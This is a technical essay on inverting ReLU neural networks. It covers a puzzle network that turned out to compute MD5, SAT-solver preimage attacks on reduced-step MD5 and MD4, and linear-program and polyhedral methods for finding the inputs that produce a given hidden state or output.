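### Two million nodes, then 20,000 variables

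Alex first spent hours trying to trace the network's sub-circuits by hand, but found none he could understand. He then wrote code to convert the whole network into an integer program, but the solver did not finish.

If a value in the network is needed 20 layers later, every layer in between has to copy it. In about 1,500 layers, 80% of the neurons only copied values. Alex removed these copies, merged duplicate neurons and dropped ReLUs whose pre-activation could never be negative, then repeated these steps because each round exposed more to simplify. This cut the program from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still did not finish.

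Next he computed bounds layer by layer and found that many nodes could only be 0 or 1. This made the SAT encoding for whole-number networks practical, with 200,000 variables. After a day, the SAT solver had reduced the problem to 20,000 variables, but then it stalled.

The simplifications worked so well at first because they removed what the builders had added to fit the computation into layers. The computation itself remained, so even the smallest possible version of the network still computes MD5 and is just as hard to invert.

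### Recognising the hash function

Alex then considered the puzzle from its designer's point of view. He reasoned that a SAT solver could probably handle a network of random weights, so the core was more likely to be a function designed to be irreversible. A plot of the layer widths also showed a pattern that repeated 32 times. He asked ChatGPT for common hash functions, ran some strings through the network, and compared the numbers at the second-to-last layer with the hashes of the same strings. Only the MD5 hashes matched.

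MD5 has 64 steps, and another participant counted 64 repeated sections in the network. Jane Street reports 32 repetitions, which would match that count if each repetition covers two steps.

The network gave the correct hash for the few strings checked, but it does not always compute MD5. MD5 uses the message's length in bits, stored as a series of bytes. A length of 384 bits, or 48 characters, should become the bytes 128, 1, 0, 0, because 128 + 1 × 256 = 384. The network instead stores 384, 0, 0, 0, although a byte cannot exceed 255. When later layers split 384 into eight bits, seven of them are 1 and the lowest is 130. The total is still correct (254 + 130 = 384), but a bit can only be 0 or 1. The error affects every string of 32 characters (256 bits) or more.

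Alex spent two days tracing this fault, hoping it would make the function reversible. He matched the neurons to the variables of an ordinary MD5 program, found the circuit responsible in the first seven layers, and worked out a modified algorithm that reproduces the network's behaviour on long strings. That algorithm also looked very hard to reverse. He wrote to Jane Street with his findings and learned that the bug was an accident.

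The intended solution was much simpler. Once someone knew that the 16 bytes were an MD5 hash, they only had to guess strings and hash them. The puzzle's description and code contained small hints that the answer was two lowercase English words separated by a space. Alex had already tried this with the 10,000 most common words, but that list was too short, and a longer one produced the answer.

Jane Street's account does not include the answer. An independent write-up, *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), gives it as "bitter lesson", after the title of a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton. The write-up dates the puzzle to February 2026, a year too late, and prints the target hash in two versions that differ by one digit. One version, which is also listed byte by byte, is the MD5 hash of "bitter lesson", so the other is probably a misprint.

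It also describes a search that took about 1.2 seconds, but the search began with phrases from Sutton's essay, and the first one was the answer. The time therefore doesn't indicate how long someone would need without a good guess.

### Why each step of MD5 makes inversion harder

Cryptographers had been attacking MD5 with SAT solvers since at least 2007. The solvers cannot invert the full function, so cryptographers usually remove its last steps and try to invert the rest.

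MD5 works on a block of 512 bits, divided into 16 words of 32 bits. A string of up to 55 characters fits in one block, since the padding and the length need at least nine of its 64 bytes. The algorithm keeps four 32-bit registers, and each step updates one of them using a message word, a constant and the current values of the registers. The update combines bitwise logic, bit rotation and addition modulo 2³², so any carry beyond the 32nd bit is dropped. A neuron can add two numbers directly, but the logic and rotation need separate bits, so the network has to handle the carries too. Jane Street's designers needed about 20 layers for an adder.

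Any single step is easy to undo by subtracting and rotating back, if we know the registers after it and the message word it used. The first 16 steps together are also easy to invert, because each uses a different word. We can choose the first 12 words freely, then solve for the last four one at a time so that each gives one register its required value.

MD5 reuses the words from step 17 onwards, and each word appears four times over the 64 steps. A word chosen to make an early step come out right also changes later steps, so every choice has to satisfy several conditions at once.

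The solvers' running times fit this explanation. Zaikin (2024), in *Inverting Step-Reduced SHA-1 and MD5 by Parameterized SAT Solvers*, weakened the last step in different ways. When he left out the message word, the extra step made the problem hardly any harder, because a solver can then undo that step directly. Leaving out any other part of the step did not make the problem noticeably easier.

### How many steps have SAT solvers inverted?

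The record for inverting MD5 is 29 of its 64 steps, which Zaikin first achieved in 2024. The latest running times come from *Preimage attacks on round-reduced MD5, SHA-1, and SHA-256 using parameterized SAT solver* (Zaikin, 2026). The table also includes MD4, an older and weaker function with 48 steps.

| Function | Steps inverted | First done with a SAT solver | Computing time in Zaikin's experiments |
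|---|---|---|---|
| MD4 | 39 of 48 | 2007 | |
| MD4 | 43 of 48 | 2022 | 17 to 51 hours on 12 cores |
| MD5 | 27 of 64 | 2012 | 4 seconds on 1 core |
| MD5 | 28 of 64 | 2012 | 32 minutes on 1 core |
| MD5 | 29 of 64 | 2024 | 4 days 17 hours on 192 cores |

On a single core, the 29-step attack would have taken about 904 days. Going from 27 to 28 steps multiplied the computing time by about 480, and going from 28 to 29 multiplied it by about 40,000. These factors are rough because the 29-step attack used a different, parallel procedure. Zaikin expects 30 steps to need new techniques, and notes that if computing time kept rising this sharply, a SAT solver would eventually be slower than trying messages at random.

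He reached 29 steps by creating 31 intermediate problems between 28 and 29 steps. In the first, the last step uses only one bit of its message word and replaces the other 31 bits with constants. Each later problem restores one more bit. He tuned the settings of Kissat, a leading SAT solver, on the easier of these problems, and this made it about ten times faster on a set of training problems.

He then used cube-and-conquer, in which one solver splits the problem into many thousands of subproblems by fixing some of the variables, and a second solver works on them in parallel. With Kissat's default settings, the same method found nothing in seven days. Eight ready-made parallel solvers also failed.

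The difficulty has little to do with the size of the formula. Zaikin's encoding of 29 steps has only 7,392 variables, far fewer than the 20,000 left in Alex's problem. The 29th step added 224 variables, and at that rate all 64 steps would need about 15,000, so Alex's solver may already have removed most of the variables that were not part of MD5 itself. He was trying to invert more than twice as many steps as anyone has managed with a SAT solver, so a better encoding or a few more days of solving would probably not have helped.

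The published attacks also solve an easier problem than the puzzle because they leave out the padding and let the solver choose all 512 bits of the block. The result does not have to be a valid message or a string of printable characters. *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (2026) includes the padding for SHA-256, a newer hash function with 64 steps, but those attacks also cover less than a third of the steps.

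### Extra constraints that can remove every solution

The results for MD4 look much closer to the full function, but they depend on a shortcut that does not work for MD5. The cryptographer Hans Dobbertin proposed this shortcut in 1998. It requires a register to equal the same constant after each of 12 particular steps.

In MD4's second round, the logic function takes a majority vote on each bit of three registers. If two of the registers equal K, the result is K whatever the third contains. The equation for the step then has only one unknown, the message word, so the constraint determines that word. This makes nine of the 16 message words constant. Zaikin (2022), in *Inverting Cryptographic Hash Functions via Cube-and-Conquer*, used these constraints to invert between 40 and 43 steps.

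The simplifications Alex used keep every solution, whereas Dobbertin's constraints remove nearly all of them to make the rest easier to find. Twelve constraints of 32 bits each remove 384 of the message's 512 bits of freedom. That leaves 128, the same as the length of the hash, so we would expect about one solution on average, and sometimes none. Zaikin's searches found between zero and four. When he found none, he changed a bit or two in one constraint and tried again, and he needed at most three attempts for any hash.

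A negative result proves only that no solution satisfies the added constraints. For some hashes, the solver correctly reported that the constrained problem had no solution, but it found one under a slightly different constraint. The same limit applies to any inversion query that adds assumptions for convenience, such as fixing part of the input.

The constraints also explain why 43 steps took about as long as 40. Steps 41 to 43 use message words that are already constants, so a solver can undo them directly from the hash. Step 44 uses an unknown word again, and Zaikin could not estimate how long that problem would take.

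Dobbertin's constraints remove every solution for MD5, so Zaikin used no extra constraints when he inverted 28 steps of it in the same work. Because there were many solutions, he could try a random sample of the subproblems, with a time limit for each, instead of working through them all. On a 12-core computer, every version of this method found a solution within two hours for each of four hashes.

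Two of those hashes were all 0s or all 1s. Cryptographers prefer such targets because anyone could hash a random message and then claim to have inverted the result, but nobody can choose a message in advance that hashes to 128 ones.

### Existence and findability

The puzzle network's target almost certainly has an enormous number of preimages. The network computes true MD5 for strings of up to 31 characters. With 95 printable characters, there are 95³¹, or about 2²⁰⁴, strings of exactly 31 characters but only 2¹²⁸ possible hashes, so each hash has on average about 2⁷⁶ (nearly 10²³) preimages of this length. There are about 2³⁶¹ strings of 55 characters, or 2²³³ for each hash, although at that length the network computes the faulty version of MD5.

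Some hashes could have many preimages and others none, so the average does not guarantee that a given hash has one. If MD5 spreads its outputs as a random function would, the chance that all 2²⁰⁴ strings miss a given hash is about e to the power −2⁷⁶, effectively zero. Nobody has proved that MD5 behaves this way, but it is a reasonable assumption, and it implies that practically any 16 bytes at the second-to-last layer are a realisable state.

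The count does not help anyone find such a string. A randomly chosen string of any length has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of giving the target, because the number of preimages grows in proportion to the number of strings. The best published preimage attack on full MD5 in Zaikin's survey of earlier work takes about 2¹²³·⁴ operations, roughly 24 times fewer than random guessing. A machine that performed a trillion operations per second would need more than 10¹⁷ years. *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents new theoretical results on MD5, but no known preimage attack on the full function is practical.

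MD5 is considered broken because researchers published its first collisions in 2004. A collision is a pair of different messages with the same hash, and the attacker can choose both. The puzzle fixes the hash in advance, so a method for finding collisions doesn't solve it.

A solver immediately proves that the state (1, 1) in the small example network is unrealisable. In the MD5 network, the target state is realisable, but a solver can run indefinitely without finding an input that produces it. A timeout therefore gives no information about whether an input exists. Alex would have been wrong to conclude from his solver's failure that the 16 bytes were unreachable.

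Guessing the form of the input makes the search manageable. A list of 10,000 words gives 100 million two-word strings, and a list of 100,000 gives 10 billion, which an ordinary computer can hash in less than a day. Partial knowledge of the input also helps SAT solvers. Zaikin cites an earlier attack on all 80 rounds of SHA-1, a hash function related to MD5, that succeeded because most of the message bits were already fixed.

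The counting argument also fails for short strings. There are about 2⁸⁵ printable strings of 13 characters, the length of "bitter lesson", so a random hash has about a 1 in 2⁴³ chance of having a preimage among them. The puzzle's hash has one because the designer computed the hash from that string.

The network almost certainly accepts more than one input of up to 55 characters, although *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* describes "bitter lesson" as the only one. That phrase is very probably the only accepted input of 13 characters or fewer. Finding another input is impractical even when one is known, because MD5 still resists second-preimage attacks.

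## Inverting layer by layer, and hidden states that no input produces

The last two layers of the MD5 network were easy to invert because only one set of 16 numbers gives an output of 1. If every layer worked like that, we could invert a whole network backwards from the output, using the state we find before each layer as the target for the layer before it. Inverting each ReLU layer would take only one linear program. But in most networks many states lead to the same target, and a solver that handles one layer at a time may return a state that the earlier layers can't produce.

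### The linear program for one layer

Suppose a layer computes h = ReLU(Wv + b), and we know h and want v. If neuron i has a positive output hᵢ, its pre-activation must equal hᵢ. If its output is zero, we know only that its pre-activation is zero or less. With wᵢ for the i-th row of W, *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* gives these constraints:

- wᵢ·v + bᵢ = hᵢ for every neuron with hᵢ > 0
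- wᵢ·v + bᵢ ≤ 0 for every neuron with hᵢ = 0

The program needs no 0/1 variables, as with the state (2, 0) in the example network. It can have no solutions, exactly one or infinitely many.

If v is the output of a ReLU layer, we also need v ≥ 0. Without that constraint, a solver could return the hidden state (5, −3) for y = 1, which has the right sum but includes −3, a value no ReLU can output. Aberdam, Simon and Elad use both this constraint and the inequalities for inactive neurons in an algorithm that inverts image generators layer by layer (*When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?*, 2020).

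### Why chaining the programs fails

For the target y = 1, the last layer's program is h1 + h2 − 1 = 1 with h1 and h2 at least zero. Its solutions form the line segment from (2, 0) to (0, 2), but inputs can produce only the two endpoints, because every input makes h1 or h2 zero. If the solver returns the midpoint, (1, 1), the first layer's program has no solution and the inversion fails.

The solver's algorithm determines which point it returns. The simplex method moves between corners of the permitted set, so it would return one of the ends and the chain would succeed by luck. An interior-point method approaches a solution from inside the set, so it would tend to return the midpoint if the objective doesn't favour either end.

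Choosing a corner doesn't work in general. If the second hidden neuron computed ReLU(x + 1) instead, the last layer's program would be the same, but the only input giving y = 1 would be x = 0.5, with hidden state (0.5, 1.5), so neither corner would be realisable. Excluding a failed state and trying again doesn't help much either, because the segment contains infinitely many others. The big-M program avoids the problem by including all the layers at once. *The Preimage of Rectifier Network Activities* (Carlsson, Azizpour and colleagues, 2017) instead passes the whole solution set back, rather than a single point.

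Having many solutions does no harm if all of them are realisable. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* contains an example with two inputs:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + 2·x2)
- h2 = ReLU(3·x1 + x2)
- y = ReLU(h1 − h2)

The target y = 1 requires h1 = h2 + 1. The two hidden pre-activations can take any pair of values, so the first layer can produce any state the solver returns. The state (1, 0) comes from inputs such as (−1, 1), and (7, 6) comes from (1, 3). Chaining therefore always finds a correct input. However, one linear program can't describe all the correct inputs, because the point halfway between these two, (0, 2), gives y = 2.

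### The shape of the set of realisable states

As x goes from −3 to 3 in the example network, the hidden state moves from (0, 3) down to (0, 0) and then across to (3, 0). The bounds on h1 and h2 allow every state in a square, but inputs in this range produce only the states on two of its edges.

Larger networks have the same structure in more dimensions. Within one linear region, the hidden state is an affine function of the input, so the region's states form a flat piece with no more dimensions than the input. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) proves that if the set of inputs to a ReLU is a union of polyhedra, the set of outputs is too. We can apply this one layer at a time to get the realisable states of any layer. The union may be non-convex, as in the example, where (2, 0) and (0, 2) are realisable but their average is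 not.

*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proves the limit on dimension for a broad class of networks, including those with ReLUs. So if a layer has more neurons than the network has inputs, its realisable states have measure zero, just as a line has no area. A state drawn at random from the square in the example has zero probability of being realisable. Slightly editing a realisable state also usually makes it unrealisable. For instance, (2, 0) is realisable, but (2, 0.01) is not.

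A narrow layer earlier in the network has the same effect as a small input. If a network maps 784 pixels to 20 neurons and then to 500, the states of the 500-neuron layer lie on pieces with at most 20 dimensions.

Layers narrower than everything before them can also have unrealisable states, although the dimension argument doesn't apply to them. The example's output is a single number, and no x in the domain makes it larger than 2. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) notes that dependencies between layers prevent some activation patterns from occurring. There is no quick general way to find unrealisable states, since even deciding whether a network can output every real number is NP-complete.

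### What "no solution" proves

For the state (1, 1), the program requires x = 1 and −x = 1. Adding the two equations gives 0 = 2. Whenever a linear program has no solution, some weighted combination of its constraints produces a contradiction like this one, so anyone can check the result without trusting the solver.

The constraints in the contradiction also determine which inputs the result covers. For (1, 1), they don't include the limits on x, so no real number produces that state. The contradiction for (3.5, 0) depends on the limit x ≤ 3, so that state is ruled out only for inputs within that limit.

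A contradiction partway through a chain shows that a particular hidden state is unrealisable, but the output may still be reachable through another state. In the example, no input produces (1, 1), but x = 2 still gives y = 1. To prove that an output is unreachable, we have to rule out every hidden state that leads to it. One contradiction is enough only if each earlier program in the chain had exactly one solution, or if the last layer's program has none.

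For a state deeper in the network, the ReLUs before it need 0/1 variables again, but if the relaxation has no solution, that still proves that no input produces the state.

### Testing a proposed state

The direct test is to fix the hidden state and solve for x. This can reject a state that came from a real input, because computers round the values they record. If a layer with 20 inputs has 250 active neurons, the program has 250 equations for 20 unknowns, and tiny rounding errors can make them inconsistent.

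A more informative test looks for the nearest realisable state. For a proposed state (t1, t2) in the example network, the solver minimises

|h1 − t1| + |h2 − t2|

subject to h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x) and −3 ≤ x ≤ 3. The minimum is zero exactly when the state is realisable, and a tolerance can allow for rounding.

This version needs 0/1 variables even for the first layer, because the nearest realisable state may have a different activation pattern. Both values in (1, 1) are positive, but requiring both pre-activations to be at least zero leaves only the input x = 0, whose state is at distance 2. If we let the pattern vary, any x of at least 0 gives the state (x, 0), at distance |x − 1| + 1, which is smallest at x = 1. By symmetry, the nearest states are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both at distance 1.

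Although (1, 1) leads to y = 1 through the last layer, both of its nearest realisable states give y = 0:

| Realisable state | L1 distance from (1, 1) | Largest difference in one neuron | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Replacing an unrealisable state with the closest realisable one can therefore change the network's output. Which state is closest also depends on how we measure distance. If we measure only the largest difference in any one neuron, all three states in the table are equally close, but they don't all produce the same output.

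Distance limits how much the output can change, but the limit depends on the later layers. In the example, the last layer's weights are both 1, so moving the hidden state by an L1 distance of 0.01 changes y by at most 0.01. If the weights were both 100, the same move could change y by 1, and further layers could multiply that change.

To check whether a real input could have the same effect as the proposed state, we should add that effect as a constraint. If we require y = 1, the nearest realisable states to (1, 1) are (2, 0) and (0, 2), both at distance 2.

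### When chaining works

A target that comes from a real input always has at least one realisable solution at each layer. If each program has only one solution, the solver must find the realisable one. Qi Lei and three co-authors prove in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* that, in a network with random weights, each program almost always has only one solution if each layer is at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before.

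Suppose a layer has k inputs, 2.1k neurons, no biases, and weights drawn independently from a normal distribution. For a given input, each pre-activation is equally likely to be positive or negative, so on average 1.05k neurons are active. Each active neuron gives a linear equation in the inputs, and any k of these equations have exactly one solution with probability 1. Inverting the layer then only requires solving these equations.

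The chance of having too few equations shrinks exponentially as k grows, but it can be large in small layers. With 20 inputs and 42 neurons, fewer than 20 neurons are on about 32% of the time. With 1,000 inputs and 2,100 neurons, fewer than 1,000 are on about 1.4% of the time.

This argument works for an input chosen independently of the weights. In *Globally Injective ReLU Networks*, Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2020) point out that at a ratio of 2.1, some different inputs still share a hidden state, because some unusual inputs turn on too few neurons. They proved that wide random layers almost certainly have such inputs at ratios up to 3.3, and almost certainly don't at ratios of 10.5 or more.

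Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2023) predicted the exact threshold in *Injectivity of ReLU networks*, using non-rigorous methods from statistical physics. Xie (2026) proved in *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer* that their formula is correct and that the threshold lies between 4 and 7. Numerical calculations put it near 6.698. So at a ratio of 3, a state recorded from a typical input almost certainly identifies that input, but someone who knows the weights could in principle find two inputs that share a state.

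With specially chosen weights, a ratio of 2 is enough, and Puthawala and colleagues show that no smaller ratio works. Their construction pairs each neuron with another whose weights point in the opposite direction. The example network's hidden layer, with ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), is the smallest case. The first layer of that network is invertible on the states it can produce, but chaining fails because the last layer narrows from two values to one.

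A layer that isn't injective for all real inputs may still be injective on a limited domain. For example, a layer that applies ReLU to each input separately is injective if all the inputs are positive. *Convex Geometry of ReLU-Layers, Injectivity on the Ball and Local Reconstruction* (2023) gives a practical way to check whether a particular layer is injective on a ball of inputs, under an upper limit on the biases.

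### How errors grow with depth

If the target contains noise, the exact equations may have no solution. Lei and colleagues therefore replace them with ranges. Suppose each value in the target may be wrong by up to ε. For a value above ε, the pre-activation must lie within ε of it. For a value of ε or less, the pre-activation can be at most ε above it. If ε is unknown, the algorithm starts with a small guess and raises it until a solution exists.

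The true vector and the recovered one both fit the noisy target to within ε, so their pre-activations at the active neurons differ by at most 2ε. Suppose the weights of those neurons turn any difference between two vectors into a difference at least c times as large, measured by the largest entry. Every entry of the recovered vector is then within 2ε/c of the truth. This error becomes the noise for the layer before, so after d layers the bound is

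(2/c)ᵈ · ε.

With c = 1, ten layers could multiply the error by 1,024. Lei and colleagues prove a bound of this form for random layers, each at least five times as wide as the one before, if the noise is small enough. Enough hidden values must be clearly larger than the noise, because mistaking an inactive neuron for an active one can leave the program without a solution.

Allowing for noise doesn't help when a hidden state is unrealisable. Applied to (1, 1) in the example network, the same algorithm finds no solution until ε reaches 1. It then returns some x between −1 and 1, and every such x gives y = 0 instead of the intended y = 1.

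### Comparison with gradient descent

Lei and colleagues tested their method on generators, which turn a short vector, called a latent code, into a larger output, such as an image. Generators suit chaining because each layer is usually wider than the one before.

The clearest test used random networks with 250 hidden neurons and 600 outputs, without noise. Each code length had 200 runs, and a run counted as a success if the recovered code had a relative error of at most 0.001. Gradient descent and the linear programs both recovered short codes every time. Gradient descent failed in every run when the code had 60 or more numbers, while the linear programs succeeded in every run until the code had 109.

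The limit of 109 fits the theory, because on average 125 of the 250 hidden neurons are on, and a run can by chance have too few equations for 109 unknowns. The limit of 60 for gradient descent is less meaningful because it depends on the settings, such as the maximum of 1,000 steps.

With noise, linear programming and gradient descent performed about equally well on random networks with layers of 20, 100 and 500 units, although gradient descent produced more outliers. When the noise was large and normally distributed, the version of the linear program that limits the largest error was less robust than gradient descent. A version that minimises the sum of the errors was more robust.

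The difference was greatest on a generator trained to produce handwritten digits, with 20 inputs, 60 hidden neurons and 784 output pixels. Gradient descent usually got stuck in a local minimum and took 72 seconds on average. The linear program that limits the largest error took 0.5 seconds, the one that minimises the sum of the errors took 1.1 seconds, and both usually recovered the code accurately. The theorem doesn't cover trained weights, so this result suggests that chaining can work outside the theorem's assumptions, but the network is small and has only one hidden layer.

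Part of the theoretical case for linear programs has since weakened. In 2019, the guarantees for gradient descent on random networks required each layer to widen by a factor that grew with the logarithm of its size. Daskalakis, Rohatgi and Zampetakis proved in *Constant-Expansion Suffices for Compressed Sensing with Generative Priors* (2020) that a constant factor is enough for a given depth. *Signal Recovery with Non-Expansive Generative Network Priors* (2022) extends the guarantees to random networks in which some layers narrow. Gradient descent can work on these networks because it adjusts the input itself, so every hidden state it reaches is one that an input produces.

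### Why leaky ReLUs are easier

A leaky ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant c, typically 0.1, instead of replacing them with zero. Dividing each negative output by c recovers every pre-activation exactly, which leaves a system of linear equations to solve for the layer's input. If the weight matrix has full column rank, meaning that every change to the input changes at least one pre-activation, the system has at most one solution.

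With leaky ReLUs in the hidden layer of the example network, x = 2 would give the state (2, −0.2). The negative value carries information that an ordinary ReLU would discard. However, (1, 1) would still be unrealisable, because it would require x to be both 1 and −1.

A layer also needs at least as many neurons as inputs to have full column rank. The example's last layer gives one equation for two unknowns, so a leaky ReLU doesn't make it invertible. Puthawala and colleagues add that inversion can be unstable when c is close to zero. With c = 0.1, dividing a negative output by c makes any error in it ten times larger.

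### Trained classifiers

The theorem for random layers does not cover trained classifiers, whose layers can narrow sharply. Fischetti and Jo's smallest digit classifier goes directly from 784 pixels to eight neurons. A hidden state of its first layer gives at most eight equations, so if any real-valued input solves them, the solutions have at least 776 degrees of freedom.

In the first layer, this freedom makes it easier to find an input, since any solution within the domain will do. In later layers, it causes the problem with (1, 1), because the solver has to pick a state from a large set in which most states may be unreachable.

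Aberdam and colleagues say that the conditions of Lei and colleagues often don't hold, even for generators, and propose a method for trained weights that relies on most neurons being off. For almost all weight matrices, only one sufficiently sparse set of hidden states fits the output if the first layer has enough active neurons, the number of active neurons more than doubles from each hidden layer to the next, and there are enough outputs. Their algorithm favours sparse states by penalising the sum of the hidden values, and they report that it outperformed gradient descent on trained generators.

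The penalty doesn't help with the example network, because every point between (2, 0) and (0, 2) has the same sum. The guarantee also doesn't suit most classifiers, because it requires the number of active neurons to grow from layer to layer, and a classifier's output layer is usually small.

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much information trained image classifiers lose at each layer. They studied nine convolutional networks, in which each layer applies the same weights to many small patches of the previous layer's output. For each layer, they fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct these patches from the layer's output and calculated the share of the patches' variance it recovered. In seven of the nine networks, the share fell from nearly 100% in the first layer whose filters cover more than one position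 to between 10% and 40% in the last such layer.

A narrowing layer can preserve much of its input if the states that reach it occupy few dimensions. In ResNet50, four layers each reduced 1,152 values to 128, but the decoder recovered anywhere from 38% to 85% of the variance, so width alone did not explain the loss. The layer with 85% received patches that varied mainly in about 450 directions, compared with about 970 for the layer with 38%. Inversion with a chain of linear programs can't benefit from this, because each program includes only one layer's constraints and leaves out the limits on which states the earlier layers can produce.

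Replacing a layer's trained weights with random ones changed the share of variance recovered by at most about 10 percentage points, averaged over each network. This suggests that narrowing hinders recovery more than training does. The percentages are lower bounds, since larger decoders recovered more from the layers that compress most. A decoder that recovers most of the variance may still not recover any patch exactly.

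## Computing all the inputs that lead to a given state

Layer-by-layer inversion fails on the example network because the solver passes back a single hidden state, which may be the unrealisable (1, 1). If we instead pass back every state that leads to the target, the set we reach at the input is the preimage. One computation then finds all the solutions or proves that there are none. However, the set can break into more pieces at every layer, so researchers compute approximations for larger networks.

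### The exact backward algorithm

The algorithm stores the current set as a union of polyhedra and repeats two steps, starting from the last layer.

One step undoes a layer's weights and biases. Suppose a polyhedron consists of all vectors a with Ca ≤ d, and the layer computes a = Wv + b. Substituting for a gives

CWv ≤ d − Cb.

This is another list of linear inequalities, so the preimage of a polyhedron under an affine map is also a polyhedron. The calculation takes two matrix products, and W doesn't need to have an inverse.

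The other step undoes the ReLUs. Forets and Schilling treat each pattern of on and off neurons in the layer separately. If a neuron is on, its output h equals its pre-activation a, and if it is off, h is 0. For each pattern, the algorithm substitutes these values into the inequalities for h and adds a > 0 for every neuron that is on and a ≤ 0 for every neuron that is off. A layer of n ReLUs can therefore turn one polyhedron into as many as 2ⁿ polyhedra.

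For the target y = 1 in the example network, the last ReLU must be on, with a pre-activation of 1. Undoing the last layer's weights gives h1 + h2 = 2. This is a whole line, which still includes impossible states such as (5, −3). The next ReLU step splits it into four cases, where a1 and a2 are the hidden pre-activations. The last step substitutes a1 = x and a2 = −x:

| Hidden ReLUs that are on | Pre-activations leading to y = 1 | Inputs |
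|---|---|---|
| Both | a1 + a2 = 2, both positive | None, because x − x can't equal 2 |
| First only | a1 = 2, a2 ≤ 0 | x = 2 |
| Second only | a2 = 2, a1 ≤ 0 | x = −2 |
| Neither | None, because 0 can't equal 2 | None |

The first row contains all the hidden states strictly between (2, 0) and (0, 2), including (1, 1). A single contradiction rules out all of them, leaving only the two ends of the segment. To invert a hidden state instead of an output, we start the same procedure at that state's layer.

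In the second row, a2 can be any negative number, so the piece has no lower limit. Forets and Schilling point out that even a single output can have an unbounded preimage. Unlike the big-M encoding, their algorithm doesn't need bounds on the pre-activations, which is how their query about the parabola network could find inputs far outside the training data. If the network has a limited domain, we intersect the result with that domain at the end.

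### How many pieces there are, and when to discard them

The preimage can have up to 2^(kn) pieces in a network with k layers of n ReLUs. The algorithm can discard a piece as soon as a linear program shows that the piece's inequalities contradict one another, because an empty set has an empty preimage.

The contradiction may not appear immediately. In the table, the last row is already empty after the ReLU step, but the first row survives until the algorithm reaches the first layer's weights. In a deeper network, a piece containing only unrealisable states could split many more times before the algorithm reaches the layer that rules it out. Bounds computed forwards from the input domain can help, because the algorithm can immediately discard any piece outside them.

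Forets and Schilling also tried networks with too many neurons per layer to list every pattern, and noticed that most of the sets were empty. They suggest following one set backwards at a time and backtracking when it is empty. Any inputs this search finds are correct, but it may miss others if it stops early.

*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* instead starts from the input side and goes through the network's linear regions. In each one, it replaces the network with its affine formula, computes the preimage of the target under that formula and intersects this preimage with the region. This avoids unrealisable states because every region consists of real inputs, but RPM also has to visit regions that never reach the target. It can process several targets in the same pass, which would be useful for testing many hidden states.

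Both approaches rely on the fact that the combinations of input, hidden values and output that satisfy all of a network's equations form a union of polyhedra, one for each activation pattern. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) states this as a theorem. If we fix the output and keep only the input coordinates, we get the preimage.

The exact answer may contain more pieces than necessary. For y = 0 in the example, the preimage is the interval from −1 to 1, but the algorithm returns it in three parts: the negative inputs, zero and the positive inputs.

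### Exact preimages in practice

Forets and Schilling trace the method to a 1999 paper by Maire, who passed polyhedra backwards through a network to extract readable rules. His assumptions excluded the ReLU, which was not yet in common use.

In 2017, Carlsson and colleagues gave a procedure for computing every input to a ReLU network that produces given activations at one layer. They describe this set of inputs, the preimage, as a piecewise linear surface, possibly with several branches. They were still testing the procedure when they submitted the paper. In the example, the preimage of y = 1 has two branches, each a single point.

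The networks in Forets and Schilling's worked examples have at most three neurons per layer. One takes a pair of numbers and assigns the pair to one of two classes. They passed the condition for one class back through three layers and obtained a non-convex set of inputs. They also tried enclosing the sets in boxes instead of computing them exactly, using a version of this network with leaky ReLUs so that the sets stayed bounded. Using boxes was about 100 times faster but gave a larger set.

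Matoba and Fleuret published another exact method in 2020. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares it with its own approximations on two tasks. In the first, a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 10 ReLUs chooses one of four parking spaces for a vehicle. The 20 ReLUs have over a million on/off combinations, but the exact preimage of each choice consisted of only 7 to 20 polytopes (bounded polyhedra). Computing each preimage still took about 53 minutes.

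The second task used nine networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system called VCAS. The exact preimages contained 131 polytopes on average, and computing them took 106 minutes. Zhang and colleagues report that the exact method could not handle their next set of networks, controllers with two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons.

*When to Trust AI* (2023) notes that exact methods are also limited to piecewise linear activation functions, such as the ReLU, because they have to divide the network into linear parts.

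### What inner and outer approximations guarantee

An outer approximation contains every solution and may contain other inputs. If it is empty, no input in the domain reaches the target, but it can be nonempty even when there is no solution.

An inner approximation contains only inputs that lead to the given state, but it may miss some. If it is empty, such an input may still exist.

Linear bounds can produce both. In the example network, the inputs that give y ≥ 1 form two intervals, from −3 to −2 and from 2 to 3. For every input, h1 ≥ x and h2 ≥ 0, so y ≥ x − 1. This lower bound is at least 1 when x is at least 2, so the interval from 2 to 3 is an inner approximation that covers half of the preimage. The bounds h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ −x give the other half. If we split the domain at x = 0, we can use the better bound on each side and find both intervals.

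An outer approximation needs an upper bound on y. Without a split, the linear bounds on the hidden neurons give only y ≤ 2, which rules out no input, so the outer set is the whole domain, three times as long as the true preimage. After a split at x = 0, the last pre-activation for x ≥ 0 is x − 1, which lies between −1 and 2, and the upper side of the triangle relaxation gives y ≤ 2x/3. This bound is at least 1 when x ≥ 1.5, so the outer set shrinks to [−3, −1.5] and [1.5, 3], which together are 1.5 times as long as the preimage. Splitting on the last ReLU removes the remaining error.

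### Outer sets that use the target

Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, enclose the preimage in a convex shape. For each of several directions c, they find a lower bound on c·x over all inputs x that reach the target. Each bound defines a half-space containing all of these inputs, and the intersection of the half-spaces is the convex shape.

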